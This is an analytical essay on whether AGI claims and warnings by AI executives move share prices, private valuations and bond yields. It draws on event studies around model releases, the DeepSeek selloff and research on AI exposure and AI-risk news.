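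But there was plenty of other news, mostly about orders for Nvidia's products. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, had just reported record quarterly revenue, and Microsoft had said late on Friday that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. NBC Philadelphia links the rise in chip shares to these two reports, and adds that Nvidia had already risen on each of the two previous trading days. Huang was also due to speak at the CES trade show after the close, according to MarketBeat. Micron gained 10.45%, about three times as much as Nvidia, which fits good news about server orders rather better than a chief executive's confidence about AGI.

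Microsoft was an imperfect proxy for OpenAI at the time because its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. An investor who took Altman literally could have concluded that Microsoft would lose access to the best models sooner, and sold the stock. That contract restriction no longer applied by September 2026. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

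Two weeks after the post, rumours were spreading that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, partly because of teasing posts by its employees, and Altman told fans to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025). A partial retraction could be a useful test, since prices that rose on the claim should then fall. But Altman posted on 20 January, a public holiday when US markets were closed, and the next day President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Any reaction to Altman's post is therefore hard to separate from the reaction to Stargate.

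### Claims that come with a result

On 20 December 2024, sixteen days before Altman's post, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company also reported o3's scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that earlier models had mostly failed. The model solved about 76% within the benchmark's normal computing limit and 88% with roughly 170 times as much computing. OpenAI's previous general model, GPT-4o, had solved about 5%.

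Investors could learn two things from the o3 announcement that were not in the blog post. The technology had improved faster than many people expected on a test that OpenAI did not design, and the better score needed far more computing, which was potentially good news for chip sellers. If Nvidia's shares rose on such an announcement, investors would be responding to news about capabilities, so the rise would be very little evidence about whether AGI claims alone raise share prices. Even o3's effect is hard to isolate, because markets had dropped sharply two days earlier after the Federal Reserve signalled fewer interest rate cuts, and a mild inflation report on the morning of the announcement helped them recover.

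Timing also weakens the January test. Investors who thought o3 brought AGI closer had two weeks to buy shares before Altman's post, so the post may not have moved prices even if AGI was what they cared about.

### Huang and Brockman in 2026

Huang's podcast remark in March was close to a pure claim of AGI, and Nvidia's share price hardly moved. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports a fall of 0.3%. Parameter reports a fall of that size in early trading on Tuesday 24 March. The podcast came out on Monday or possibly Sunday, so the figure may miss the first reaction.

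Parameter lists a second forecast from Huang, that Nvidia's annual revenue could reach $3 trillion in the coming years. Revenue in the last financial year was $215.9 billion, so this would be a fourteenfold increase. Investors can value this forecast far more easily than a claim about AGI, and any who newly believed it should have bought heavily. Judging by the share price, few did, perhaps because they had heard similar forecasts from Huang before.

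Brockman made his September claim as OpenAI introduced a new model. Fried (2026) published the remark in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* at 2 p.m. in New York on Thursday 3 September, two hours before the market closed. Microsoft finished the day up 2.7% and Nvidia up 1.8%. Subtracting the S&P 500's gain leaves abnormal returns of 1.6% and 0.7%.

Neither is remarkable, and both have competing explanations. Nvidia had said it would buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $13 billion. *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street* (Veiga, 2026) also mentions falling bond yields and remarks by a Federal Reserve governor that made an interest rate rise look less likely. *Dow Jumps 624 Points as Treasury Yields, Rate-Hike Odds Drop* (Venema, 2026) credits good results from the software company Snowflake with lifting software shares. Meta competes with OpenAI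 but rose 3%, more than Microsoft, which would be surprising if investors had mainly been rewarding OpenAI's partners for Astra.

Three days later Huang wrote on X that Astra, trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, meant that AGI had arrived. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, called it Huang's most provocative statement of the AI boom. The critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Nvidia fell 2% on Tuesday 8 September, when US markets reopened after Labor Day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.6% as the Dow Takes the Real Hit* (2026) reports falls of 0.56% for the S&P 500 and 0.18% for the Nasdaq, so Nvidia's abnormal return was about −1.4% relative to the S&P 500 and −1.8% relative to the Nasdaq. Dittman (2026), in *Dow Falls 628 Points as Rate Pressures Rise*, blamed interest rates for the wider decline.

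By contrast, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity and has OpenAI as a major customer, rose. Roytburg reports a jump of 15%, while *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, gives a closing gain of about 11.7% and identifies no new deal to explain it. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that investors were responding by trading shares in the companies most dependent on OpenAI: SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave. On this view, they were reacting to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year.

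Luria's explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the day's winners rose in response to capability news rather than to Huang. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Astra came out on Thursday afternoon, so US investors had all of Friday to buy CoreWeave. SoftBank trades in Tokyo, which was open on Monday, so investors there could have reacted to either event before Tuesday's 2% gain. CoreWeave's shares had also fallen for months because of worries about its debt, and shares like that can rebound sharply on little news.

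Luria thinks traders now sell Nvidia shares when they want money to buy something else. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year before, and Luria commented, "They're so good that nobody believes it can continue". One of Nvidia's directors had also just filed to sell up to $1 billion of shares.

Nvidia's abnormal returns averaged 0.7% over the three event days for which a market return was available (2.9%, 0.7% and −1.4%). If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns was 2%, the average over three independent events would have to reach about 2.3%, more than three times the observed figure, to be statistically significant. Two of the events fell in the same week and concerned the same model, so they may not be independent. A real effect of 1% per claim could easily have gone undetected.

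Musk's AGI claims can't be included in the sample. Tesla, the obvious listed company to study, was a separate business from xAI, and its share price depends on cars and on Musk's other promises. The timing of the claims is also a problem. On 17 September 2025, the day of one claim, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and reports said that Chinese regulators had told companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, either of which could have moved share prices. The 18 October post was on a Saturday, when the US stock market was closed.

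### August 2025: Altman says investors are overexcited

If leaders' statements can raise prices, they should also be able to lower them. In August 2025 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a small group of reporters that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI". In the same answer, he called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns of AI Bubble Amid Soaring Industry Investment* (2025). Shibu (2025) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Thinks We’re in an AI Bubble* that Altman compared the mood to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and described the valuations of some start-ups as "insane".

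Technology shares fell on Tuesday 19 August. Fortune (2025) lists the losses: 3.5% for Nvidia, 5.4% for its rival AMD, 5.9% for Oracle and 9.4% for Palantir, which sells AI software to companies and governments. The Nasdaq lost 1.4% and the S&P 500 lost 0.7%, so Nvidia's abnormal return relative to the S&P 500 was about −2.8%. On Wednesday the selling spread to Asia, where SoftBank lost 7% to 9%, depending on the report.

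Many headlines attributed the fall in tech stocks to Altman's warning, including Nolan's (2025) *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*. Nolan's headline also named a second cause, an MIT report that was circulating widely that week. The report had concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from their investments in generative AI.

The timing slightly favours the MIT report as the explanation. The Verge published Altman's remarks on Friday 15 August. Share prices usually react to a famous person's remarks within minutes, but the big fall came on the second full trading day after publication, when the MIT finding was more recent news. The pattern of losses fits both explanations. Palantir fell most, and bad news about corporate AI projects should hurt a seller of corporate AI software most. But Palantir's shares were also among the most expensive in the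 market relative to sales, so a warning about overexcited investors should have hurt them badly too.

The fall may have had no specific cause. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) thought investors simply felt the rally was due for a pullback. The same report notes that the MIT researchers had blamed failures on how companies adopted AI rather than on the quality of the models. Alibaba and Tencent barely dipped and the Chinese chip maker SMIC rose 3%, which would be unlikely if investors everywhere had lost faith in AI.

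Even if Altman did cause part of the fall, he did so by commenting on prices, not by making a claim about AGI. His warning was more credible than a boast would have been, because he sees what investors are offering and has reason to want them to keep offering it. Less than two months later, investors bought OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, two thirds more than in March.

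### What investors paid for OpenAI and Anthropic

A longer-term version of the hype claim is that years of leaders' talk about AGI have raised the price investors will pay for stakes in the labs. Funding rounds are too rare and too private for an event study, but they can show whether valuations have grown faster than sales. The figures below come from company announcements and press reports at the time. Revenue is annualised (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve), and most figures are rounded.

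| OpenAI | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $80 billion | $2 billion | 40 |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 44 |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $5.5 billion (December 2024) | 55 |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $13 billion (August) | 38 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |

| Anthropic | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
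|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $18.4 billion | $0.1 billion | 184 |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1 billion (start of year) | 62 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion (August) | 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |

The ratios of valuation to revenue mean very little for 2023. OpenAI was worth about $29 billion at the start of that year, nearly a thousand times its 2022 revenue of roughly $30 million. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in May 2023 and had hardly any revenue.

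Revenue growth accounts for more than all of the rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations between early 2024 and early 2026, because the ratio of valuation to revenue fell at both companies. OpenAI's valuation rose 10.7-fold from early 2024 to March 2026, while its revenue rose twelvefold and its ratio fell by 11%. Anthropic's valuation rose about 21-fold from early 2024 to February 2026, while its revenue rose 140-fold and its ratio fell by 85%.

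The ratios are quite sensitive to the date of the revenue figure. The one for March 2025 uses OpenAI's revenue from the previous December. Using its annualised revenue in June, about $10 billion, gives a ratio of 30, so the apparent peak in early 2025 may be mostly due to the choice of dates. *Sam Altman might be right* (Edwards, 2025) cites the $13 billion figure from August 2025 as a reason to think that AI was not a bubble like the Dutch tulip mania, but that figure is two months older than the valuation beside it.

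A valuation after a funding round includes the money just raised. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation included $122 billion of new cash and commitments, and without them the ratio for March 2026 is 30 rather than 36. Investors in these rounds also often have a right to be paid before other shareholders if the company does badly, so multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares overstates what the ordinary shares are worth.

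Ratios normally fall as a young company grows, because less of its growth still lies ahead, so their fall while AGI talk got louder doesn't show that the talk had no effect. A simple calculation gives an idea of the growth investors must have expected. Suppose they want a return of 20% a year and think that a mature AI company will be worth eight times its revenue. Over five years, a 20% return multiplies their money by 2.5. OpenAI's ratio of 36 then requires its revenue to grow about elevenfold in that time, from $24 billion to about $270 billion. Anthropic's ratio of 27 requires its revenue to grow more than eightfold, to nearly $120 billion.

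OpenAI's valuation is consistent with AGI talk having had a large effect or none. Without the talk, investors might have expected revenue to grow only fivefold, and the valuation-to-revenue ratio would have been 16. In that case the talk would account for more than half of the valuation, and the ratio would still have fallen since 2024. Alternatively, investors with no view on AGI might have seen that sales had just grown twelvefold in two years and concluded that another elevenfold in five was reasonable.

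A rising ratio would have been just as ambiguous. Investors might have accepted a story uncritically, or seen the next model, or valued distant profits more because interest rates had fallen. A falling ratio could reflect weaker belief in AGI, or stronger belief in AGI combined with weaker belief that any one lab will profit from it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them "kind of like Uber and Lyft", which earn money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple.

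xAI's fundraising in 2024 looks more like what the critics describe. In late October Musk said that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. At that moment xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. It had been worth $24 billion in May. However, Musk had been making both kinds of statement since well before May, and in the meantime xAI had built one of the world's largest AI computing clusters, in Memphis.

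### Safe Superintelligence: a price without revenue

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "within reach", and that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe one. Investors valued the company at about $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion in April 2025. It had no product or revenue at either date, so its ratio of valuation to revenue can't be calculated.

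Investors were therefore paying for something they expected to exist later. Their investment can be roughly compared to a lottery ticket. If success would be worth $500 billion in today's money and failure nothing, a price of $5 billion implies a 1% chance of success and $32 billion implies 6.4%. But the price would also reach $32 billion if the chance stayed at 1% and investors' estimate of the prize grew to $3.2 trillion, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean they thought success was more likely. Failure isn't really worth nothing either, because a larger company might pay a great deal just to hire the team.

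This is the strongest evidence that investors will pay for the idea of superintelligence. I don't think anyone could explain the $32 billion valuation without that idea.

The source of the belief is harder to establish. The founders made their boldest claim at the launch and said little in public afterwards. That claim can help explain why the company was worth billions in September 2024, but not why it was worth 6.4 times as much seven months later.

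Part of that rise was industry-wide. OpenAI's valuation rose by a factor of 1.9, from $157 billion to $300 billion, over almost the same months, while o3 and similar models showed a new way to make AI systems more capable. Dividing 6.4 by 1.9 leaves a factor of about 3.4 specific to Safe Superintelligence. Its investors may have seen promising research that the public has not, or they may have bid up the price of a small number of shares.

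Sutskever's record probably contributed a lot to Safe Superintelligence's valuation. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on image recognition that started the modern boom in neural networks, and later led research at OpenAI through the development of GPT-4. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025, and investors valued it at about $12 billion that summer, before it had released a product. Murati had talked mostly about making AI easier to understand and customise, and much less about superintelligence. A famous founder from OpenAI could evidently raise money at a valuation in the billions without promising superintelligence, though Safe Superintelligence, which did promise it, was worth nearly three times as much.

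## Share prices around model releases and AI risk news, to 2025

Leaders have made few prominent claims about AGI, and most came alongside other news. Model releases are far more common, usually have exact dates, and give investors information about what AI can do. No samples comparable to those of model releases exist for warnings or AGI claims, but economists' studies of releases indicate roughly how strongly share prices react to AI news when they react at all.

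### ChatGPT and the companies whose work it could do

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, without claiming that AGI was near or warning of danger. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues studied whether investors then revalued companies according to how much of their employees' work the technology could do. Most of these companies were potential customers for AI rather than sellers of it.

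Eisfeldt and colleagues started from a US Department of Labor database that divides 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to score each task 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5. An occupation's exposure was the average score of its tasks, which was high for telemarketers and proofreaders and zero for stonemasons. The researchers then used online professional profiles to estimate how many people each company employed in each occupation, and from that calculated the exposure of 2,518 listed US companies. Among the largest, IBM and Intuit ranked near the top, and Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla near the bottom.

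The main test tracks a long-short portfolio from 30 November to 14 December. The portfolio buys shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and bets against the least exposed fifth, so its return is the difference between the two groups' returns. Adjusted for market movements, its return was 0.44% a day (test statistic 4.70), or almost 5% over the 11 trading days.

Averaging over hundreds of companies makes a gain this small detectable. The unadjusted gain was 0.45% a day, with a test statistic of 3.53. If the days were independent, this implies that the portfolio's daily return had a standard deviation of about 0.4%. The standard deviation of a single chip maker's residual return might be 2%, five times as much.

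Other news may have moved share prices during the fortnight. On the day of the release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled slower interest rate rises, and the S&P 500 gained 3.1%. An inflation report followed on 13 December and a rate decision on 14 December. The most exposed companies employ mostly office workers, and their shares may respond to interest rates differently from those of restaurants and shops.

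Eisfeldt and colleagues found that the daily gain falls to 0.35%, which is still significant, after adjusting for five standard factors, including company size and profitability. The gain is 0.38% without technology and professional services companies, and comparisons within industries give similar results. The portfolio made no significant gain just before or after the fortnight, and the original gain did not reverse. I think these checks make interest rates an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, though all the evidence comes from one event.

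In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported that finance and transport shares lost value in those two weeks, while publishing and computing shares gained. More exposed property companies did worse than less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to replace them. The difference between the most and least exposed companies kept growing and passed 9% by the end of March 2023.

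Part of the later growth came in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. Eisfeldt and colleagues did not repeat their test on GPT-4 because investors already knew the model existed and were only waiting to learn its release date and abilities. In a talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), Schubert said more generally that investors eventually anticipate such releases and price them in. ChatGPT suited an event study unusually well because few people expected it. An AI executive's repeated remarks about AGI are less suitable because people expect them.

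In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) treated the release of ChatGPT as news about AI's dangers. They compared companies with high and low ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. After controlling for how much AI could raise each company's productivity, they found that low-scoring companies' shares trailed those of high-scoring ones by 4 percentage points over two weeks. The social scores accounted for most of the effect, especially the parts on data privacy and security. Option prices also implied a greater risk of large falls.

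So investors can apparently price some dangers of AI within days, even without a warning. But these dangers were leaks and misuse of data, which cost particular companies money in ordinary ways. The result also depends on the same two weeks as the productivity result, when the same interest rate news came out.

### DeepSeek: a week's delay and a 17% fall

On 20 January 2025, a public holiday in the United States, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Nvidia's shares rose 3.6% over the next four trading days, in a week when President Trump announced the Stargate data centre plan. On Monday 27 January the shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $590 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

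| 27 January 2025 | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | AI and networking chips | −17% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −21% |
| Alphabet | Cloud, AI models, advertising | −4% |
| Microsoft | Cloud, software, stake in OpenAI | −2% |
| Meta | Social media, open AI models | +2% |
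| Apple | Phones and computers | +3% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −1.5% |

Nvidia's abnormal return was about −15.5% assuming a beta of 1, or −14.8% assuming a beta of 1.5. If its residual standard deviation was 2%, the test statistic was below −7. An effect that large is obvious without a careful event study, but the result depends heavily on the choice of window. Nvidia's shares rose over the first two trading days after R1's release.

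Almost all of the technical information was already public before 27 January. R1 had been out for a week, and the figure that alarmed investors, a training cost of about $5.6 million, came from DeepSeek's December report on V3, the model on which it built R1. Public attention grew over the weekend, as DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's US download chart and a long essay by Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, on the case for betting against Nvidia circulated widely among investors.

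This complicates event studies, which rely on prices absorbing public information quickly. If investors can take a week to react to a model that anyone could download and test, they might also take a week to react to a warning. The DeepSeek episode is also some evidence that commentary can move prices, because Emanuel's essay and the weekend's discussion consisted mostly of arguments about known facts. But those arguments concerned chip sales and profit margins, which investors know how to include in a valuation.

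Investors who sold Nvidia shares reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a good model with far fewer chips than American labs used, other companies could also buy fewer. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued late on Sunday, before US markets opened, that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. If the computing needed for each task falls by 90%, total demand for computing falls only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks.

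Others thought investors had misread the cost. The $5.6 million covered the rental value of the chips for V3's final training run. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the hardware, as DeepSeek's report partly acknowledged. In an essay later that week, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs, and that labs would spend the savings on training better models. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competed with DeepSeek and his essay argued for stricter limits on chip exports to China.

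The pattern of losses fits a fear of lower spending on data centres better than a simple loss of faith in AI. Chip makers and electricity companies fell most, while Apple and Meta, which could benefit from cheap models, rose. Investors seem to have been unsure of their interpretation, because Nvidia rose 8.9% on Tuesday, recovering 44% of the loss, but closed on Friday at $120.07, not far above Monday's close. The large cloud companies later maintained or raised their spending plans, and Nvidia passed its January record in June.

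According to the hype argument, frightening or impressive talk raises chip makers' market value because it makes AI look powerful. DeepSeek's model made AI look more powerful, but Nvidia's market value fell because investors thought powerful AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. An AGI claim should therefore raise Nvidia's share price only if investors believe it and expect AGI to need a lot of Nvidia's hardware.

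### Sixty-five releases and the "AI beta"

The studies of ChatGPT and the DeepSeek episode each cover a single shock. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) combines 65 releases between March 2024 and early 2026. It uses share prices, rather than companies' products or employees, to identify which companies were exposed to AI.

Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. For each week they calculated how fast three things grew: the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users. They combined the three growth rates into a single index, the AI factor. Then they fitted the following line to each company's share returns over the previous 13 weeks:

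company's return = alpha + AI beta × AI factor + market beta × market return

A company has a high AI beta if its shares tend to outperform the market in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. Borri and colleagues re-estimated the betas every week and sorted companies into five groups of about 680.

Among large US companies, the advertising software company AppLovin had the highest average AI beta, and Expedia and the power company NRG Energy were also near the top. Moderna had the lowest, and the chip maker AMD was also near the bottom. Technology companies as a whole averaged close to zero. Each estimate rests on only 13 observations, so many individual betas must be largely noise, and the method is usable only because it averages over hundreds of companies. But the portfolio includes a bet against AMD, so it is not a portfolio of "AI stocks" in the usual sense, and its returns cannot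 show how releases affect Nvidia or the labs' partners.

For the event study, Borri and colleagues collected 29 model releases by five frontier providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek) and 36 by other companies, such as Mistral, xAI and Alibaba. They measured the return around each release on a long-short portfolio that buys the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas and shorts the fifth with the lowest. The table gives average returns, with test statistics in brackets. The three-day window runs from the trading day before the release to the day after, and the six-day window runs from the release day to five trading days later.

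| Window and adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Three days, none | 1.127% (2.59) | 0.464% (1.49) |
| Three days, market model | 1.089% (2.21) | 0.285% (0.86) |
| Three days, six factors | 0.609% (1.62) | 0.281% (1.19) |
| Six days, market model | 1.225% (2.12) | 0.705% (1.75) |
| Six days, six factors | 0.932% (1.80) | 0.251% (0.72) |

Under the market model, the test statistic for the three-day return passes the usual cutoff of 1.96 around frontier releases but not around other releases. The data are still compatible with no difference between the two returns, so they don't establish that investors care about frontier models and ignore the rest. Dividing each return by its test statistic gives standard errors of 0.49% and 0.33%. The returns differ by 0.80%, with a standard error of about 0.59% if the two sets of releases are independent, so the test statistic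 for the difference is only 1.35.

The frontier result also weakens under a stricter adjustment for six factors: the market's return, company size, value, profitability, investment and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). Momentum is an obvious rival explanation because high-beta companies had already been doing better over the previous year. With this adjustment, none of the returns in the table reaches the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

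The portfolio also made money when no lab released anything. Overall, it gained an average of 0.60% a week (test statistic 2.85), which would compound to about 37% a year. That is far too much to be a normal reward for bearing risk and must partly reflect a short and unusual period. In weeks without a frontier release, the portfolio still gained 0.34%, or about 0.2% per three days. Unless the market model already removes this drift, most of the 0.285% gain around other releases would have happened anyway.

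Some releases also came too close together to count as separate events. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so their three-day windows share two days. Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025, during that month's tariff crash, and its window includes the Friday, when the S&P 500 fell 6%. If the estimate of the portfolio's market beta was wrong by 0.3, that day alone would shift the Llama 4 result by 1.8 percentage points, but the average over 29 releases by only 0.06 points.

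The measured reaction to DeepSeek's R1 depends heavily on the event window. Borri and colleagues start counting on 21 January, the first trading day after its release. Their three-day window ends on 22 January, before the selloff, while the six-day window ends on 28 January and includes both the selloff and that day's partial recovery. Their calendar lists 27 January separately as the date when the US market recognised R1, but the event study uses only the release date.

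Model releases probably move the shares that usually rise with AI use by about 1% over three days, although the evidence is only moderately strong. Part of the movement seems to begin before the release, perhaps because investors hear rumours or expect a launch. Labs also promote their models heavily on release day, often with large claims about the future, so these returns cannot show how much of the effect comes from the model and how much from what executives say about it.

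Borri and colleagues recalculated the AI betas while controlling for worldwide Google searches about artificial intelligence, and the portfolio's average weekly gain rose from 0.60% to 0.69%. If public excitement explained the gain, controlling for searches should have reduced it. Searches are a crude measure of what investors believe, but at least in this sample, the portfolio's gains seem more closely related to AI use than to search interest.

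### News about AI risk

Shen studied news about harm, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles that each contain at least one term for AI and one for risk. Such articles grew from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

Software found 18 recurring topics in the articles. Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles on each topic and kept the 14 topics for which at least five of the 20 discussed real or potential harm from AI. The next step was to compare each topic's 50 most characteristic words with definitions from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which divides AI risks into seven domains, and keep only the closest matches. Four domains matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The domain for AI system safety and failures did not match any topic.

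For each of the four domains, Shen calculated how much more coverage appeared each day than the previous day's coverage would predict. A share's beta to a domain's news is high if the share usually rises after such surprises and low if it usually falls. Every month Shen sorted companies by these betas and measured the next month's returns. If investors require extra return for holding shares sensitive to a domain's news, the high-beta and low-beta groups should earn different returns on average.

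Only misinformation passed this test. Companies with high betas to misinformation news outperformed those with low betas by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, depending on which standard factors Shen adjusted for, with test statistics from 1.81 to 2.23. Without any adjustment, the difference was 0.43% and not significant (test statistic 1.52). Shen also estimated the premium using individual companies rather than groups. The misinformation premium was significant in all 30 variants, while none of the 90 estimates for the other three domains was significant.

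Shen's "misinformation" series has a misleading name. It comes from a single topic, whose most characteristic words include "trump", "president", "tiktok", "election" and "policy", and its highest points mostly coincide with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen therefore interprets a rise in the series as a sign that the rules for AI are becoming clearer, which investors should welcome. On this interpretation, companies with high betas do badly when policy is uncertain, and investors demand a higher return for holding them.

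The interpretation is plausible, but Shen arrived at it after seeing the results. If investors had regarded more news about AI misinformation and regulation as bad, shares that rose on such news would have served as insurance, and theory would predict lower returns on them. High-beta companies were found to invest more heavily, which gives the policy explanation some support, since companies with big plans have more to gain from settled rules.

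The betas were also unstable. When Shen formed the groups, the average betas of the highest and lowest fifths differed by 0.0916. During the following month, when Shen measured returns, they differed by only 0.0044. Most companies that had looked sensitive to the news were hardly sensitive to it a month later. It is hard to see why investors would demand half a percent a month for an exposure that mostly disappears, but the second method's results are too consistent to dismiss easily.

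The premium existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the extinction warnings of 2023 cannot have created it. The misinformation series may still include some news about catastrophe. One event behind its peaks is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Shen's method assigns coverage of the declaration to a topic about politics and policy.

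### Why a missing premium is not indifference to catastrophe

Shen has no series for AI safety and failures because no topic's vocabulary matched the repository's definitions for that domain closely enough. Stories about extinction seem most likely to fall under the topic with words such as "human", "model", "researcher" and "chatgpt". Shen's method assigned 71% of that topic to malicious use and 29% to privacy and security. Investors' views about catastrophe may therefore have been mixed into two series that mostly cover drones, hackers and data breaches.

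Even a clean series about catastrophe would have yielded an estimate of a risk premium, which is the extra return investors require each year for holding a share that tends to do badly in bad times. An event study instead measures an announcement reaction, a single change in price when investors learn something.

Suppose a share pays $10 a year forever and investors require a 10% return, so it costs $100. A warning then makes the share seem riskier, and investors require 10.5%. The price drops to $95.24, because $10 is 10.5% of that. An event study would find a 4.8% fall on the day. A study of premiums would have to find an extra return of half a percentage point a year from then on, or about 0.04% a month. The standard error of Shen's monthly estimate for misinformation was about 0.26%, more than six times as large, so such a study would almost certainly miss the premium that caused the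 4.8% fall.

A warning can also lower a share's price without creating a premium. If investors still required a 10% return but now expected the share to pay only $9.50 a year, the price would fall to $95 and later returns would be 10%, as before. If investors had priced in the danger long ago, the share would carry a premium but its price would not react to the warning.

Shen's study is even less suitable for detecting immediate reactions because it matches each trading day's news with the next trading day's share returns. Shen did this to avoid using information that investors did not yet have. If the Journal reported a warning at ten in the morning and prices reacted by noon, the betas would not include that reaction.

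Shen's test can only detect differences between companies, so, like abnormal returns, it would mostly miss a fear of extinction that hurt all shares about equally. Such a fear might be easier to detect in interest rates, which depend on how much people care about having money in the future.

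## Bond yields and beliefs about transformative AI

An interest rate is the price of having money now instead of later, so in theory it depends on whether people expect to be alive later and how rich they expect to be. Government bond yields may therefore reveal whether investors believe that AI will cause human extinction or make economies grow many times faster than they do today, beliefs that are hard to see in share prices. Economists call AI with effects this large "transformative AI".

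### What bonds can show that shares cannot

A share price depends on the profits investors expect and on how much they think future money is worth today. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that faster growth could raise profits and still lower share prices, because investors would discount those profits more heavily. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices, so it is hard to tell from a rise or fall in the stock market what investors believe about transformative AI.

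A US government bond makes fixed payments, so its price depends much less on company profits than a stock's price does. Its yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. Yields fall when bond prices rise. An MIT Sloan article about the main study in this section mistakenly reports that bond prices fell, but it was yields that fell. The most useful bonds for studying beliefs about transformative AI are TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because their yields measure real interest rates.

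Bond yields can also reflect fear of extinction, which mostly cancels out of abnormal returns. A yield depends on how people value money at a future date relative to money today, and they can spend today's money whatever happens later.

### The interest-rate argument

Suppose a saver is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. She is slightly impatient, so she would want $101 back even if she expected nothing to change. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, she would want about $102, because she might not be alive to spend the money. If she also expects her income to be 2% higher next year, an extra dollar will be worth about 2% less to her then, so she would want about $104.

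Uncertainty about income has the opposite effect. Losing some income would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would please her, so she wants some savings to fall back on and will lend at a slightly lower interest rate.

If the market rate is below what most people need, they lend less and borrow more until it rises. In the version of the argument that Chow and colleagues give for uncertain growth, this leads to:

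real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × expected growth − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

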